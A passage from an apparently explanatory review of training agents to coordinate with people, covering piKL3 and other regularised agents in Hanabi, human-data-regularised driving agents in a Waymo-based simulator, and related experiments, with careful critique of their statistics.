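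piKL-IL lets both players search independently anyway, because the correct version would have been too slow to produce 250,000 games. Without a penalty, this does cause harm. In *Learned Belief Search*, the average fell from 24.48 with one searcher to 24.34 with two. With a human anchor, the opposite happened, because the penalty kept both players close to what the other expected. In the experiments of Jacob and colleagues with players who always took their most probable action, a second searcher raised the average by about half a point at each of λ = 1, 2, 5 and 10, the values that piKL-IL uses. No theorem guarantees this, so another game would need a new test. Hu, Wu and colleagues also describe a sound alternative, in which only one player searches and the new network learns only from that player's moves.

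The search has another limitation, which probably helps with human partners. Each player assumes the other's policy is fixed, so the search can't find pairs of changes that only help if both players make them. Fickinger and colleagues built a search that finds such pairs, and it scored higher when programs played together, most clearly in a harder version of Hanabi with only two hint tokens. They ran the search once and gave the result to both players. A person can't be given the result this way, and a change that only works if both players make it is in effect a new convention.

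### A best response that prefers human moves

The second step, piKL-BR, uses reinforcement learning to find a good response to the piKL-IL network, whose skill setting changes at random from game to game. In ordinary Q-learning, the agent keeps an estimate Q(h, a) of the points still to come if it takes action a after seeing history h. After each move, it updates the estimate using the reward r it received and its estimate for the best next action. piKL-BR changes only the choice of that next action:

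Q(h, a) ← r + γ Q(h′, a′), where a′ maximises Q(h′, a′) + λ ln π_BC(a′ | h′).

Here h′ is the history at the agent's next turn, γ discounts later points, and π_BC is the human clone. The agent chooses its actual moves by the same rule, apart from some random exploration during training. The rule picks the action that the piKL formula would make most probable, and Cicero chose its orders in the same way.

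With λ = 0.1, an action that the clone takes one time in a hundred has to be worth about 0.46 points more than one it almost always takes for the agent to choose it, and a one-in-a-million action has to be worth 1.4 points more. These are small amounts in a game with 25 points, so the penalty mostly affects close decisions, which are where a best response is most likely to exploit quirks of its partner model. In the matching game, pressing the useless button gained 0.09 points per round. If the clone pressed it one time in a thousand, the penalty at λ = 0.1 would be 0.69, and the agent would not press it.

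The clone's probabilities affect which action the agent chooses, but the agent never subtracts a penalty from Q, so Q remains an estimate of points. The objective described earlier for longer games puts the penalty in the reward instead, so Q includes future penalties as well as points. The two approaches can lead to different moves.

Suppose people choose moves X and Y equally often. After X, the best continuation is worth 22 points, but people choose it only 1% of the time and usually choose one worth 21. After Y, the usual continuation is also the best one and is worth 21.7. piKL-BR would take the rare continuation after X, because 22 minus the 0.46 penalty for an unusual move is still more than 21. But it penalises only the present move, so when choosing between X and Y it values X at 22 and Y at 21.7, and chooses X. An agent with the penalty in its reward also counts the later penalty,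 so it values X at only 21.54 and chooses Y, which avoids having to make an unusual move later.

Researchers who study learning from fixed datasets call these approaches a value penalty and policy regularisation, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Wasserstein Regularization via Optimal Transport Maps* (2025) still uses both terms. *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compared them and found the value penalty performed slightly better in most cases. Those experiments measured reward without a human partner, so they don't show which approach is easier for people to play with. The value penalty may suit people better because it steers the agent away from situations that lead to confusing moves, but Hu, Wu and colleagues didn't test it in Hanabi.

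piKL-BR scored 22.99 with the piKL-IL network at its λ = 10 setting and 23.34 at λ = 1. These averages are 1.2 and 0.7 points higher than the network scored with a copy of itself. Part of the improvement comes from the lower λ, and part from the fact that reinforcement learning can optimise a whole sequence of moves, while the search behind piKL-IL optimises one at a time.

### Search during play

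The third step guards against blunders in situations unlike those seen in training. On each turn, piKL3 runs a search with 5,000 simulations, using piKL-BR for its own future moves. For the partner's moves, it uses another network trained on the piKL-IL games, but without the skill input, so that it doesn't have to estimate its partner's skill.

The search uses piKL-BR as its anchor, and λ = 2 keeps it close to that anchor. If piKL-BR gives one move 100 times the probability of another, the search ranks the less likely move higher only if its estimated score is more than 9.2 points better. Few moves make that much difference, but losing the last life late in the game does. Only the agent searches here, so two independent searches can no longer mislead each other. But the person may still play differently from the partner model, which would make both the guesses about the agent's hand and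 the simulated moves partly wrong.

### One game each with 56 people

For the first experiment, Hu, Wu and colleagues recruited 56 testers through Reddit, the BoardGameArena forum, Twitter, Facebook advertisements and two Discord channels for Hanabi enthusiasts. Each tester played one game with piKL3, one with BR-BC and one with a human expert, in random order and without practice. The experts came from a Discord group and had each played for more than 500 hours. The researchers turned off chat and gave everyone random usernames. They also made both agents wait longer when several moves looked similarly good, so that testers couldn't identify them by their response times.

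The table gives average scores with standard errors. Testers rated their own skill.

| Testers | With human experts | With BR-BC | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (56) | 14.54 ± 1.47 | 16.73 ± 1.27 | 17.18 ± 1.28 |
| Newcomers (2) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 ± 7.07 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.12 ± 2.65 | 14.82 ± 2.42 | 14.47 ± 2.63 |
| Intermediate (23) | 14.57 ± 2.27 | 19.48 ± 1.64 | 18.52 ± 1.79 |
| Experts (14) | 23.14 ± 0.60 | 16.93 ± 2.41 | 19.29 ± 2.14 |

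Hu, Wu and colleagues conclude that piKL3 is a better partner than human experts for a varied group of people. The overall averages support this only weakly. piKL3 leads by 2.6 points, with a standard error of about 1.9 if the two sets of games are treated as independent, so the lead could easily be chance. The comparison may be more precise than that because the same people played with both partners. But the lead would pass the usual test of significance only if testers' scores with the two partners had a correlation of at least 0.53, and the paper doesn't report the individual scores needed to check this.

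The 42 testers who were not experts averaged 11.7 points with human experts, 16.7 with BR-BC and 16.5 with piKL3. Both agents led by about five points, a little more than twice the standard error. Choosing this group after seeing the results makes the evidence weaker than it looks, but it is still fairly likely that non-experts score higher with these agents than with human experts.

Lost games probably account for most of this difference. With human experts, the beginners' average and standard error are almost exactly what ten games scoring zero and seven averaging 22 would produce. With either agent, five or six zeros would fit. An expert who gives a hint with a special meaning may well lead a beginner to play a wrong card. Both agents learned from ordinary players' games, or from simulated players anchored to them, so their play should depend less on specialist conventions.

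Expert testers did best with other human experts, averaging 23.14 points, compared with 19.29 with piKL3 and 16.93 with BR-BC. Hu, Wu and colleagues suggest that experts share a few well-known sets of conventions, which they learn from the same forums and discussion channels. Experts also tend to play on other websites, so the training data contained few of their games.

Whether the agents "outperform experts" therefore depends on who the testers are. A quarter of the testers in this experiment were experts. If each group's average stayed the same, human experts would score higher than piKL3 once more than about 56% of testers were experts.

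The experiment gives almost no evidence about whether piKL3 is better than BR-BC. piKL3 averaged 0.45 points more per game, with a standard error of about 1.8. That is 25 points over all 56 games, and a single newcomer's game with piKL3 accounted for 20 of them. BR-BC scored slightly higher with beginners and intermediate players, while piKL3 scored higher with experts. This pattern would make sense, since piKL3's training partners were all fairly strong, but all of these differences are well within the error.

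### Repeated games with experts

Hu, Wu and colleagues predicted that piKL3's advantage would appear with experts and ran a second experiment to test this. Each expert played up to 20 games, alternating between the two agents. The experts knew which agent they were playing with and earned $0.60 for every point.

| | With BR-BC | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 111 | 113 |
| Average score | 21.21 ± 0.59 | 22.23 ± 0.52 |
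| Perfect games (25 points) | 22.5% ± 4.0 | 31.9% ± 4.4 |

Hu, Wu and colleagues report p values of 0.097 for the difference in scores and 0.058 for the difference in perfect games. A p value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two agents were equally good. The researchers don't say which test they used, but the values match one-sided tests, which count only differences in piKL3's favour. The scores differ by 1.02 points with a standard error of 0.79, for which a one-sided test gives 0.097. A standard one-sided test on the perfect games, 36 of 113 against 25 of 111, gives 0.058.

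Two-sided tests, which also count differences in BR-BC's favour, would give p-values of about 0.19 and 0.12. One-sided tests are defensible because the researchers had predicted the direction before this experiment, but even their p-values are above the usual threshold of 0.05. Together, the two results are not much stronger evidence than either one alone, because they come from the same games and every perfect game raises the average score.

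The paper's discussion cautiously calls these results "strongly suggestive", but its abstract says that piKL3 "beats" the baseline and its conclusion claims superiority. The data are consistent with a true advantage of anywhere from about −0.5 to 2.6 points. Hu, Wu and colleagues rightly point out that a point is worth more near the top of the scale. In their experience, improving an agent from 20 points to 21 takes about as much training as reaching 20 from nothing. That makes a one-point gap more important, but no more likely to be real. A team that loses its last life after scoring 23 points forfeits them, which lowers an average over 112 games by about 0.2, so five such games would lower it by as much as the entire difference.

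A standard calculation shows how many games a firmer answer would take. Multiplying each standard error by the square root of the number of games gives standard deviations of about 6.2 points for BR-BC and 5.5 for piKL3. To detect a difference δ with 80% probability in a two-sided test at the 0.05 level, the number of games per agent has to be

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (6.2² + 5.5²) / δ².

For δ = 1.02, this gives about 520 games with each agent, four to five times as many as the experts played. If the true gap is one point, the experiment had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting it. Detecting a true difference in perfect games as large as the one observed would take about 350 games per agent.

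These figures treat every game as independent, although each expert played many of them. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, corrects for a similar problem, because treating repeated samples as independent makes the standard error too small. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) derives a sample-size formula that adjusts for it. In Hanabi, repeated play could make the comparison either more or less precise than if the games were independent. The experts alternated between the agents, so differences in their overall skill largely cancel out, which makes it more precise. But the difference between agents may vary a lot from expert to expert, and more games by the same people wouldn't reduce that uncertainty. The paper doesn't report how many experts took part, but the limit of 20 games each means there were at least 12.

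Paying players $0.60 a point for 1,040 games would cost roughly $13,500, and finding enough experts would take further work. Such costs are one reason Dizdarević and colleagues built their human proxies, which they describe as cheap and reproducible partners for evaluation.

### Practice can hide a difference between agents

Experts scored higher in the repeated games than in the single games of the first experiment. Their average rose from 19.29 to 22.23 with piKL3, and from 16.93 to 21.21 with BR-BC. The earlier averages come from only 14 games each and the groups of experts may have differed, so part of the increase could be chance. Practice probably helped too, because an expert who knows which agent they are facing and has played it several times can learn how it uses hints and adapt.

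A later experiment suggests how much such knowledge can help. Hu and Sadigh (2023), in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, trained Hanabi agents with the same rule as piKL-BR, but replaced the human clone with a language model's judgement of which moves fit a written instruction. One instruction told the agent to play cards after a colour hint, and the other told it to do so after a rank hint. Ten people each played one game with each agent, one without seeing the agent's instruction and the other after reading it. They averaged 7.8 points without the instruction and 18.7 with it, and lost all three lives in six games without it and one game with it.

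With only ten people, the size of the effect is uncertain, but the difference is nearly three times its standard error. In these games, whether an agent was a good partner depended mostly on whether the person knew its convention. If experts can work out a convention for themselves over several games, a repeated experiment will understate how much two agents differ as partners for a stranger. The second experiment with piKL3 is therefore a better test of how well experts can learn to play with each agent than of how well they play with it at first.

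### No single step can take the credit

piKL3 differs from BR-BC in three ways at once: it trained with stronger partners, it used a penalty during training, and it searches during play. To find out which of these matters, one would run ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time. Hu, Wu and colleagues didn't have the budget to do this with people.

The scores with simulated partners don't provide the missing evidence. BR-BC scored 23.19 with the human clone, and piKL-BR scored about the same with the piKL-IL network, but the paper doesn't report how either agent scored with the other's partner. It also gives no score for piKL-BR with search added. If piKL3 really is about a point better with experts, the whole improvement could in principle come from the search during play, and one could add that search to BR-BC without any penalty in training.

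The perfect games are weak evidence against that explanation. At λ = 2, search mainly prevents disasters, so it should turn zeros into ordinary scores more often than it turns 24 into 25. A real increase in perfect games would therefore point towards the stronger training partners or the penalty, but the difference between 36 and 25 perfect games is too small to conclude much from.

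## Can the penalty be built into training, without search?

Diplodocus, Cicero and piKL3 search before they act, but a car that has to choose an action ten times a second has little time to search. The alternative is to apply the penalty only during training, as piKL-BR did, and then act directly on the trained network's output. But piKL-BR still needed search to produce its training partners. In the methods described here, the agents mostly train with copies of themselves. This is risky because, as in the matching game, the copies can settle on the wrong convention together if the penalty is too weak.

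### How a few observations can select a convention

Lerer and Peysakhovich called their early version of the idea observationally augmented self-play. Each simulated agent receives a small sample D of recorded behaviour from the group that the trained agent will later join. A record consists of a situation s and the action a that a member of the group took there. The agent then maximises

expected reward + λ Σ ln π(a|s),

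where the sum runs over the records in D. The second term is the usual objective of behavioural cloning, so the method is simply self-play and cloning at the same time. The experiments all used λ = 1.

Even a sample far too small for cloning alone can be enough, because the group is assumed to have settled into an equilibrium and the agent only needs the records to learn which one. In traffic, for example, self-play already teaches the agent to reach its goals and avoid collisions, so it may need only a few records to learn which side of the road to drive on.

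The tipping works through the basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which training ends in a particular convention. Lerer and Peysakhovich mention a game in which five agents each choose A or B and score a point for every other agent that makes the same choice. Suppose the agents start at random and take turns switching to the better option, staying put if the two are equally good. They will all end up on whichever letter had the majority at the start, so A has a 50% chance of becoming the convention. If two of the agents start on A because that choice was observed, A wins unless the other three all start on B, so its chance rises to 88%. With three observations of A, it is certain to win.

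In this example, the records only set the starting point. Forcing agents to keep matching the records can backfire, because if one of the five must always play A, a new equilibrium appears in which the other four play B.

Lerer and Peysakhovich prove a general version for two-player games in which the players take turns adopting their best response. The theorem assumes that this process always converges, and that the closer one player is to a convention, the closer the other's best response is to it. Under these assumptions, starting from the observed actions never shrinks the basin of the right convention, and there is at least one situation where observing the group's action enlarges it. Such a situation exists because a starting policy that would end in the wrong convention can be changed to match the group's actions one situation at a time. After the last change, the policy matches the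 group completely and is in the right basin, so one of the changes must have moved it there.

The theorem doesn't determine how much the basin grows or which situations matter. It also covers only the choice of starting point. The experiments instead kept the imitation term throughout training, because there is no simple way to set a neural network's action in one situation without changing its actions in others. A constant term could in theory create new equilibria, as in the five-agent game. Reducing λ to zero over time would prevent this, but Lerer and Peysakhovich found a constant λ good enough in practice.

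In the traffic grid, 20 records, two for each of the ten agents, were enough for a new agent to learn which side to drive on. It earned close to the reward of agents trained together with the group, while a clone trained on the same records drove badly. In the language task, cloning was enough for the speaker, who only has to learn which symbol goes with each of three landmarks. The listener also has to learn how to move. Cloning failed badly for the listener, but self-play with a fairly small sample succeeded.

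The third experiment tested a convention that self-play hardly ever finds. Two agents move around an 8 × 8 grid containing two plants and a stag. Stepping on a plant earns 1 point, and stepping on the stag earns both agents 5 points, but only if they step on it simultaneously. Early in training neither agent hunts reliably, so hunting rarely succeeds and both learn to collect plants. Ordinary self-play did not reach the hunting convention in any run, and Lerer and Peysakhovich had to change the rewards to produce a partner that hunts. Agents trained under the original rewards with a moderate number of records from such hunters often learned to hunt too, and scored more than pairs that had trained together without records.

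The future partners in all three experiments were trained agents that had settled on one convention, so the results don't resolve Carroll and colleagues' objection that people may not have settled on one.

### Asking the clone in every situation

The imitation term only acts directly on situations in the sample. Elsewhere the agent is free to drift, which matters more in games with thousands of loosely connected situations than on a grid where drivers keep to one side throughout. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, train a clone first and then compare the agent with it in every situation the agent visits. They call their method human-regularised PPO, or HR-PPO. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. HR-PPO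 adds a penalty to the loss that PPO minimises:

L = (1 − λ) L_PPO + λ KL(τ‖π).

As before, τ is the fixed clone and π is the agent. Dizdarević and colleagues use the same loss to train Hanabi agents and call the method HDR-IPPO (human-data-regularised independent PPO). "Independent" means that each player learns as if the others were part of the environment.

This penalty is closely related to the imitation term. KL(τ‖π) is Σ τ(a) ln τ(a) − Σ τ(a) ln π(a). Training the agent can't change the first sum, so minimising the penalty means minimising the second term, which is cloning again with the clone's probabilities in place of a recorded human action. The clone's prediction of what a person would do serves as the label for every situation that self-play produces. Those predictions can be poor in situations unlike the human data, which are also the ones where self-play is most likely to stray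 from human behaviour.

HR-PPO's penalty compares the two policies in the same order as tree search, the reverse of piKL's, so it mostly discourages an agent from giving up actions that people take. λ is also no longer in units of reward, because PPO rescales the reward signal before using it. Cornelisse and Vinitsky first write the objective with the penalty inside the total of future rewards, but their loss adds it separately, so the agent doesn't learn to avoid situations in which it would later have to act unusually. piKL-BR has the same limitation.

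### In Hanabi, the clone stops losing whole games

Dizdarević and colleagues trained four agents this way to serve as their human proxies. Each agent started from a clone's weights and then played with copies of itself for five billion steps. The table compares each clone with the agent trained from it, when each plays with copies of itself.

| Players | λ | Clone's score | Agent's score | Clone's zero-score games | Agent's zero-score games |
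|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 19.6 | 22.6 | 11.4% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 19.0 | 23.0 | 17.7% | 0.04% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 5.2 | 20.9 | 75.8% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 0.15 | 7.3 | 21.2 | 66.0% | 0.2% |

The improvement is 3 to 4 points with two players and about 14 to 16 with three. Nearly all of it comes from no longer losing all three lives, which gives a score of zero. Excluding those games, the clones average about 22.1 and 23.0 points with two players and about 21.5 with three, which is roughly what the trained agents score. The games that clones survive may be the easier ones, but self-play evidently did more to prevent zero scores than to teach better tactics. Search near a clone had much the same effect in Jacob and colleagues' experiments.

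The agents also became somewhat worse than the clones at predicting people. Their accuracy was 3 to 8 percentage points lower on human games that neither had trained on.

To test whether the penalty was necessary, Dizdarević and colleagues repeated the training from the same clones with λ = 0. In the three-player game, the clone scored about 7 points with two copies of itself but 18.92 with two of the penalised agents, so it has learned the conventions and mainly needs partners whose play doesn't collapse. The agent trained without the penalty scored 6.93 with the same two partners.

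That comparison is less conclusive than it looks, because the unpenalised agent played badly with every partner, scoring only 3.99 even with copies of itself. Its play collapsed early in training and recovered slowly, and Dizdarević and colleagues note that this didn't happen with other training settings. Its low score with the penalised agents could therefore reflect poor play as much as unfamiliar conventions.

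### How strong the penalty has to be

An experiment with two players distinguishes between the two explanations. Dizdarević and colleagues trained a new clone, which averages 19.53 when it plays with itself, and then trained a series of agents from it for 20 billion steps each. The agents differ only in λ. In the table, accuracy is measured on unseen human games, and the other columns count results in 5,000 games between copies of the same agent.

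| λ | Accuracy | Perfect games | Zero-score games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.7% | 143 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 43.3% | 247 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 57.1% | 1,351 | 0 |
| 0.13 | 60.5% | 1,599 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 63.4% | 1,821 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 65.6% | 1,564 | 3 |
| 0.50 | 66.3% | 1,280 | 21 |
| 0.70 | 66.8% | 1,166 | 113 |

The clone predicts human moves with 67.4% accuracy. This time the agent with λ = 0 plays competently, since it never lost all its lives and beats the clone's average score, but it predicts human moves less than half as accurately. When either this agent or the one with λ = 0.01 plays with the clone, the team does much worse than two clones would. The agents with stronger penalties mostly raise the clone's score. So the unpenalised agent learned to play well, but in a way that no longer fits the clone's conventions.

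*Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020), a follow-up to the work of Lerer and Peysakhovich, argues that starting from a model trained on the group's behaviour can only make self-play more likely to reach the group's convention. That may well be right, but such a start doesn't guarantee that self-play will reach the convention. Both of the incompatible agents started from the clone. In the matching game, copies that started from the clone always stayed with the human convention, even under a weak penalty, but in Hanabi, starting from the clone with a small penalty was not enough.

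At the other extreme, a very strong penalty preserves the clone's blunders. With λ = 0.70, the agent lost all its lives in 2.3% of games. The average score with copies peaked at 23.42 with λ = 0.13, and perfect games were most common at λ = 0.20. Between roughly 0.13 and 0.30, an agent loses 2 to 7 points of accuracy and almost never scores zero. This range won't carry over to other games or even to much longer training, because with weaker penalties the divergence from the clone was still growing during the run.

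Each λ has only one agent, and the test of compatibility is somewhat circular. Every agent started from the same clone, was pulled towards it by the penalty, and was then tested with it as a partner. The results therefore show that the penalty preserves the clone's conventions, which may differ slightly from people's.

### Half an hour of human driving

Driving suits these methods because strangers on a road have to coordinate without having practised together. Cornelisse and Vinitsky trained their agents in a two-dimensional simulator built on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of short traffic scenes recorded by the robotaxi company Waymo's cars. Each scene lasts nine seconds and contains 12 vehicles on average. Every tenth of a second, an agent chooses one of 651 combinations of acceleration and steering. It starts where a recorded vehicle started and earns a reward of 1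 for getting within two metres of where that vehicle ended up. The simulator removes any vehicle that hits another or leaves the road. Agents get no reward for keeping their distance or obeying traffic rules, because the researchers wanted the penalty to produce that behaviour.

The researchers cloned the drivers of the recording cars in 200 scenes, a total of 30 minutes of driving. The data are imperfect because the researchers had to infer each driver's actions from the recorded positions. When they fed these actions back into the simulator, 9% of the recording cars went off the road. They tried nine values of λ, and 0.06 worked best.

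Cornelisse and Vinitsky report in their summary that the agent reaches its goal 93% of the time, with 3.5% of vehicles leaving the road and 3% colliding. Those figures come from the 200 training scenes, with copies of the agent driving every vehicle. The table gives results for 10,000 new scenes, both with copies driving every vehicle and with one agent among human drivers whose recorded movements are replayed exactly.

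| Agent | Goal, with copies | Collision, with copies | Goal, among replays | Off-road, among replays | Collision, among replays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 49.2% | 14.1% | 44.0% | 19.1% | 14.4% |
| Self-play, no penalty | 85.7% | 8.9% | 67.4% | 7.0% | 27.3% |
| HR-PPO | 86.7% | 6.4% | 76.3% | 9.3% | 14.7% |
| HR-PPO, trained among replays | 76.5% | 10.3% | 72.7% | 11.9% | 11.4% |

Among replayed human drivers, the penalty roughly halves the collision rate of self-play, from 27.3% to 14.7%. HR-PPO still collides as often as the clone, but it reaches its goal far more often. Cornelisse and Vinitsky conclude that training with copies works better than training directly among replayed drivers, but this holds only for reaching the goal. The version trained among replayed drivers collided with them less often.

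The penalty gives no clear advantage when agents act among copies of themselves. The researchers repeated the training with ten random seeds on 50 scenes, and the unpenalised agents collided less often (3.3% against 5.0%) and reached their goals more often. One would expect a small loss among copies, because the penalised agents give up some reward to stay close to human behaviour.

The penalty matters most where vehicles have to coordinate. In the training scenes, 73% of vehicles could reach their goal without crossing anyone's path. When at least one path crossed theirs, unpenalised agents collided with replayed drivers 40% to 65% of the time. HR-PPO's collision rate with replayed drivers stayed within about 5 to 8 percentage points of its rate with copies of itself, however many paths crossed. After watching 50 scenes, Cornelisse and Vinitsky attributed the difference to a driving style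 closer to the recordings and to larger gaps between vehicles.

HR-PPO also drives more like the recorded people than unpenalised self-play does. When it drives among copies of itself in the training scenes, its speed differs from the human driver's by 1.8 on average, compared with 5.1 for unpenalised self-play and 0.8 for the clone. Its position deviation score is 0.54, compared with 1.32 for unpenalised self-play and 0.31 for the clone. The position scores are only useful for comparing agents. They are not average distances in metres, because the formula divides by the number of time steps outside the square root.

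### What replayed drivers can't show

A replayed driver doesn't react to the agent. A person would usually brake for a car that cuts in, but a replayed car drives straight into it. Cornelisse and Vinitsky acknowledge that this limits how well any agent can coordinate and hides failures that would appear only if other drivers responded. For example, replays can't show whether an agent's hesitation at a junction would confuse people, or whether two polite drivers would wait for each other indefinitely.

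The test also has a bias that probably favours penalised agents. The recorded movements were partly responses to the driver the agent replaced. If that driver slowed down to let a car merge, the car will pull in at the recorded time whether or not the agent slows down. An agent that keeps to the original driver's timing finds the same gaps in traffic, while a faster one may reach a junction before the other cars have cleared it. The penalty makes an agent's timing more human, so it would reduce collisions with replayed cars even if it didn't improve coordination with people who can react.

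Cornelisse and Vinitsky examined HR-PPO in 200 scenes with replayed human drivers and found 27 failures. They attributed about 35% to failing to anticipate the human drivers, and most of the rest to problems unrelated to coordination, namely sharp turns, unreachable goals and errors in the data.

### A hundred times more practice

HR-PPO trained for 140 million steps over five days. Simulators have since become far faster. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained a similar agent for 20 billion steps in about 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. They kept the same direction of the penalty, with λ = 0.075, and started the agent from random weights. They also added a reward of −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. They varied how much human driving went into the clone and tested each agent among replayed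 drivers in 10,000 new scenes. An at-fault collision is one the agent caused, which excludes cases such as a replayed car hitting it from behind.

| Human driving used for the clone | At-fault collisions | Off-road | Drives completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no penalty) | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
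| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

With 30 minutes of human data, the penalty reduced at-fault collisions to a third. The differences between using 30 minutes and 30 hours of data were within the margin of error. But the penalised agents left the road about twice as often, so with 30 minutes of data the share of safe, completed drives hardly changed. The penalty replaced failures that involve other people with failures that mostly don't, which is still worthwhile if the aim is compatibility.

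The remaining collisions were also less violent. Without the penalty, 23.3% of collisions changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 2.0% for a penalised agent. The average severities that Cornelisse and colleagues report are harder to trust, because they give 2.10 metres per second for the unpenalised agent, but the shares of collisions they list above 1, 5 and 15 miles per hour imply an average of at least 2.5 metres per second.

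Even a poor clone was enough to produce these gains. The clone trained on 30 minutes of data completed only 37% of drives among replayed people, yet the agent regularised towards it completed 97%. HR-PPO had shown a similar improvement on a smaller scale, leaving the road less often than the inferred human actions did. The reward apparently corrects heavily penalised mistakes, such as driving off the road, while the clone influences the choice between ways of driving that earn equal reward.

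Speed is the clearest example. Because later rewards counted for slightly less, the agent without the penalty drove as fast as it safely could and finished in 38 steps on average, compared with 64 for the penalised agent. Along the direction of travel, the unpenalised agent was 13.3 metres from where the human had been, and the penalised agent was 5.6 metres away. Penalised agents also followed at greater distances and gave way more at junctions. Some of the fall in collisions may come from better timing relative to the replays, which the experiment can't separate from better coordination.

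The figure of "thirty minutes of human data" also excludes the recorded starting positions and destinations that all of these agents used, including the unpenalised ones. These came from as many as 50,000 scenes. Cornelisse and colleagues regard this information as much cheaper to collect than driving demonstrations, but it still comes from people.

A larger anchor may make driving more realistic. *SPACeR* (2025) uses as its anchor a pretrained model that predicts traffic movements one token at a time. It reports more realistic driving than earlier self-play, with networks about 50 times smaller and 10 times faster than the best imitation models. According to Cornelisse and colleagues, the anchor had learned from the full Waymo training set of 500,000 scenes, and pedestrians and cyclists followed their recorded paths while the agents trained. The agents could have picked up human habits from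 these road users as well as from the anchor.

More realistic agents aren't always safer. On a standard measure of resemblance to recorded traffic, Cornelisse and colleagues' agents scored 0.680 without the penalty and 0.725 with it. A model trained by imitation on the whole dataset scored 0.755, but it collided with replayed drivers more often (1.6%) and was far worse at completing its drives.

### Do rewards and physics already fix the conventions?

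An unpenalised agent that completes 96.7% of its drives among replayed people evidently shares with them most of what it needs to drive. Much of driving follows from facts that apply to everyone: collisions do harm, cars take time to stop, and roads have edges. These facts don't determine which side to drive on, as the two conventions in Lerer and Peysakhovich's traffic grid show. But agents rarely have to choose a side in the Waymo scenes, because one that starts in the right-hand lane, with a goal further along it, has little reason to cross to the other side.

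The average success rate also includes the many drives in which nobody's path crosses the agent's. A proper test of conventions requires situations where two drivers want the same piece of road. Cornelisse and colleagues tested the agents on the 200 hardest interactive scenes they could find. At-fault collisions among the penalised agents rose from 0.7% to between 2.1% and 2.8%, and the unpenalised agents were again clearly worse. This suggests that shared rewards and physics leave some conventions undetermined, though replayed traffic is a particularly unreliable test in such close encounters.

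Engineers can instead write the missing conventions into the reward. GIGAFLOW, a driving system from 2025, learned by self-play without human driving data. Cornelisse and colleagues count nine individually tuned terms in its reward, along with various randomised features of the simulation. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) reports that training also varied the weights of these terms, so that the agent met copies of itself with many different driving styles. The paper describes the result as robust, after ten days of training and 1.6 billion simulated kilometres.

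More practice alone doesn't seem to have the same effect. The same study trained agents by self-play for up to 100 billion steps and tested them with copies of themselves and with cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that keeps a safe gap to the car in front. These cars react, though not like people. At the end of training, agents still did worse with them than with copies, even when the reward included terms for comfort and lane alignment.

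*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), a more recent attempt to build on GIGAFLOW, shows which conventions agents can fail to learn without human driving data. The agents were trained on a map of Tartu, Estonia. In test scenarios, they almost always turned from the correct lane and crossed junctions without colliding. But they ignored stop signs, collected reward improperly at traffic-light stop lines, and relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. They also fell short of GIGAFLOW on two standard benchmarks.

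We would expect self-play to produce the last of these faults. If every car an agent has met makes room for it, pushing into a gap is safe, and the agent never has a collision from which to learn otherwise. The problem with stop signs is different, because stopping at an empty junction only delays the agent, and a reward for arriving safely gives it no reason to stop. Copies of the agent that all ignore the signs can learn to avoid one another, but a human driver on the other road relies on them to stop. An engineer who knows the rule can add a reward term for it, as long as the term is hard to game. It is difficult to specify how much room people expect in a merge, or how long they wait before taking their turn, but half an hour of recorded driving contains many examples of both.

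Researchers still pursue both approaches. *SHRED* (2026) trains cars, cyclists and pedestrians together without an anchor, recorded trajectories or recorded starting positions, and gives each type of road user its own rewards. No agent in these driving experiments, with or without a penalty, shared a road with a person who could react to it.

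## Is human data needed, and how much of it?

In the driving simulator, half an hour of recorded behaviour was enough to cut at-fault collisions to a third, and agents that had never seen a person drive still completed most of their drives safely. An agent might therefore manage without human data if its training prepares it for partners unlike itself. Overcooked and Hanabi are better tests of this than replayed traffic because the partners react to the agent. Researchers have built agents for both games without human data and tested some of them with people.

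### Sixteen games per kitchen

The best-known evidence for human data comes from Overcooked. Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens (about 18,000 time steps per kitchen). They trained one model to imitate the players in half of the recordings, for use as a practice partner, and another to imitate those in the other half, for use as a simulated human in testing. Their BR-BC agent first practised with itself and then gradually switched to the practice partner. They compared it with a self-play agent and an agent from population-based training, in which a small group of agents learn together and modified copies of the best replace the worst.

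Each of the 60 people in the trial played all five kitchens with one of these agents. Teams with the BR-BC agent scored significantly higher overall than teams with the self-play agent (p = 0.01) or the population-based one (p < 0.01). In some kitchens they also outscored pairs of people.

One kitchen is a ring, where two cooks block each other unless both walk in the same direction. The agents trained without human data usually stuck to one direction for each part of the task, and kept colliding with the person until the person gave way. The BR-BC agent stuck to the shorter route when carrying a plate to a finished soup, but tended to follow the person's choice of direction when carrying onions.

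Carroll and colleagues raised another possible explanation for their results. A clone acts more randomly than a self-play partner, so it leads the agent into a wider range of situations. The agent may have benefited from this variety, regardless of whether it came from people. They thought this unlikely, partly because population-based training also provides several partners but had the same problem as self-play. However, their population contained only three agents, which may have been too few to test the idea.

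### Variety without people

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tested it with a much larger group of partners. Their method, fictitious co-play, has three steps:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, each from a different random start, so that they settle on different conventions.
2. Save three versions of each: the untrained network, one that earns about half the final reward, and the finished agent.
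3. Freeze all 96 versions and train a new agent to score well with whichever one it meets.

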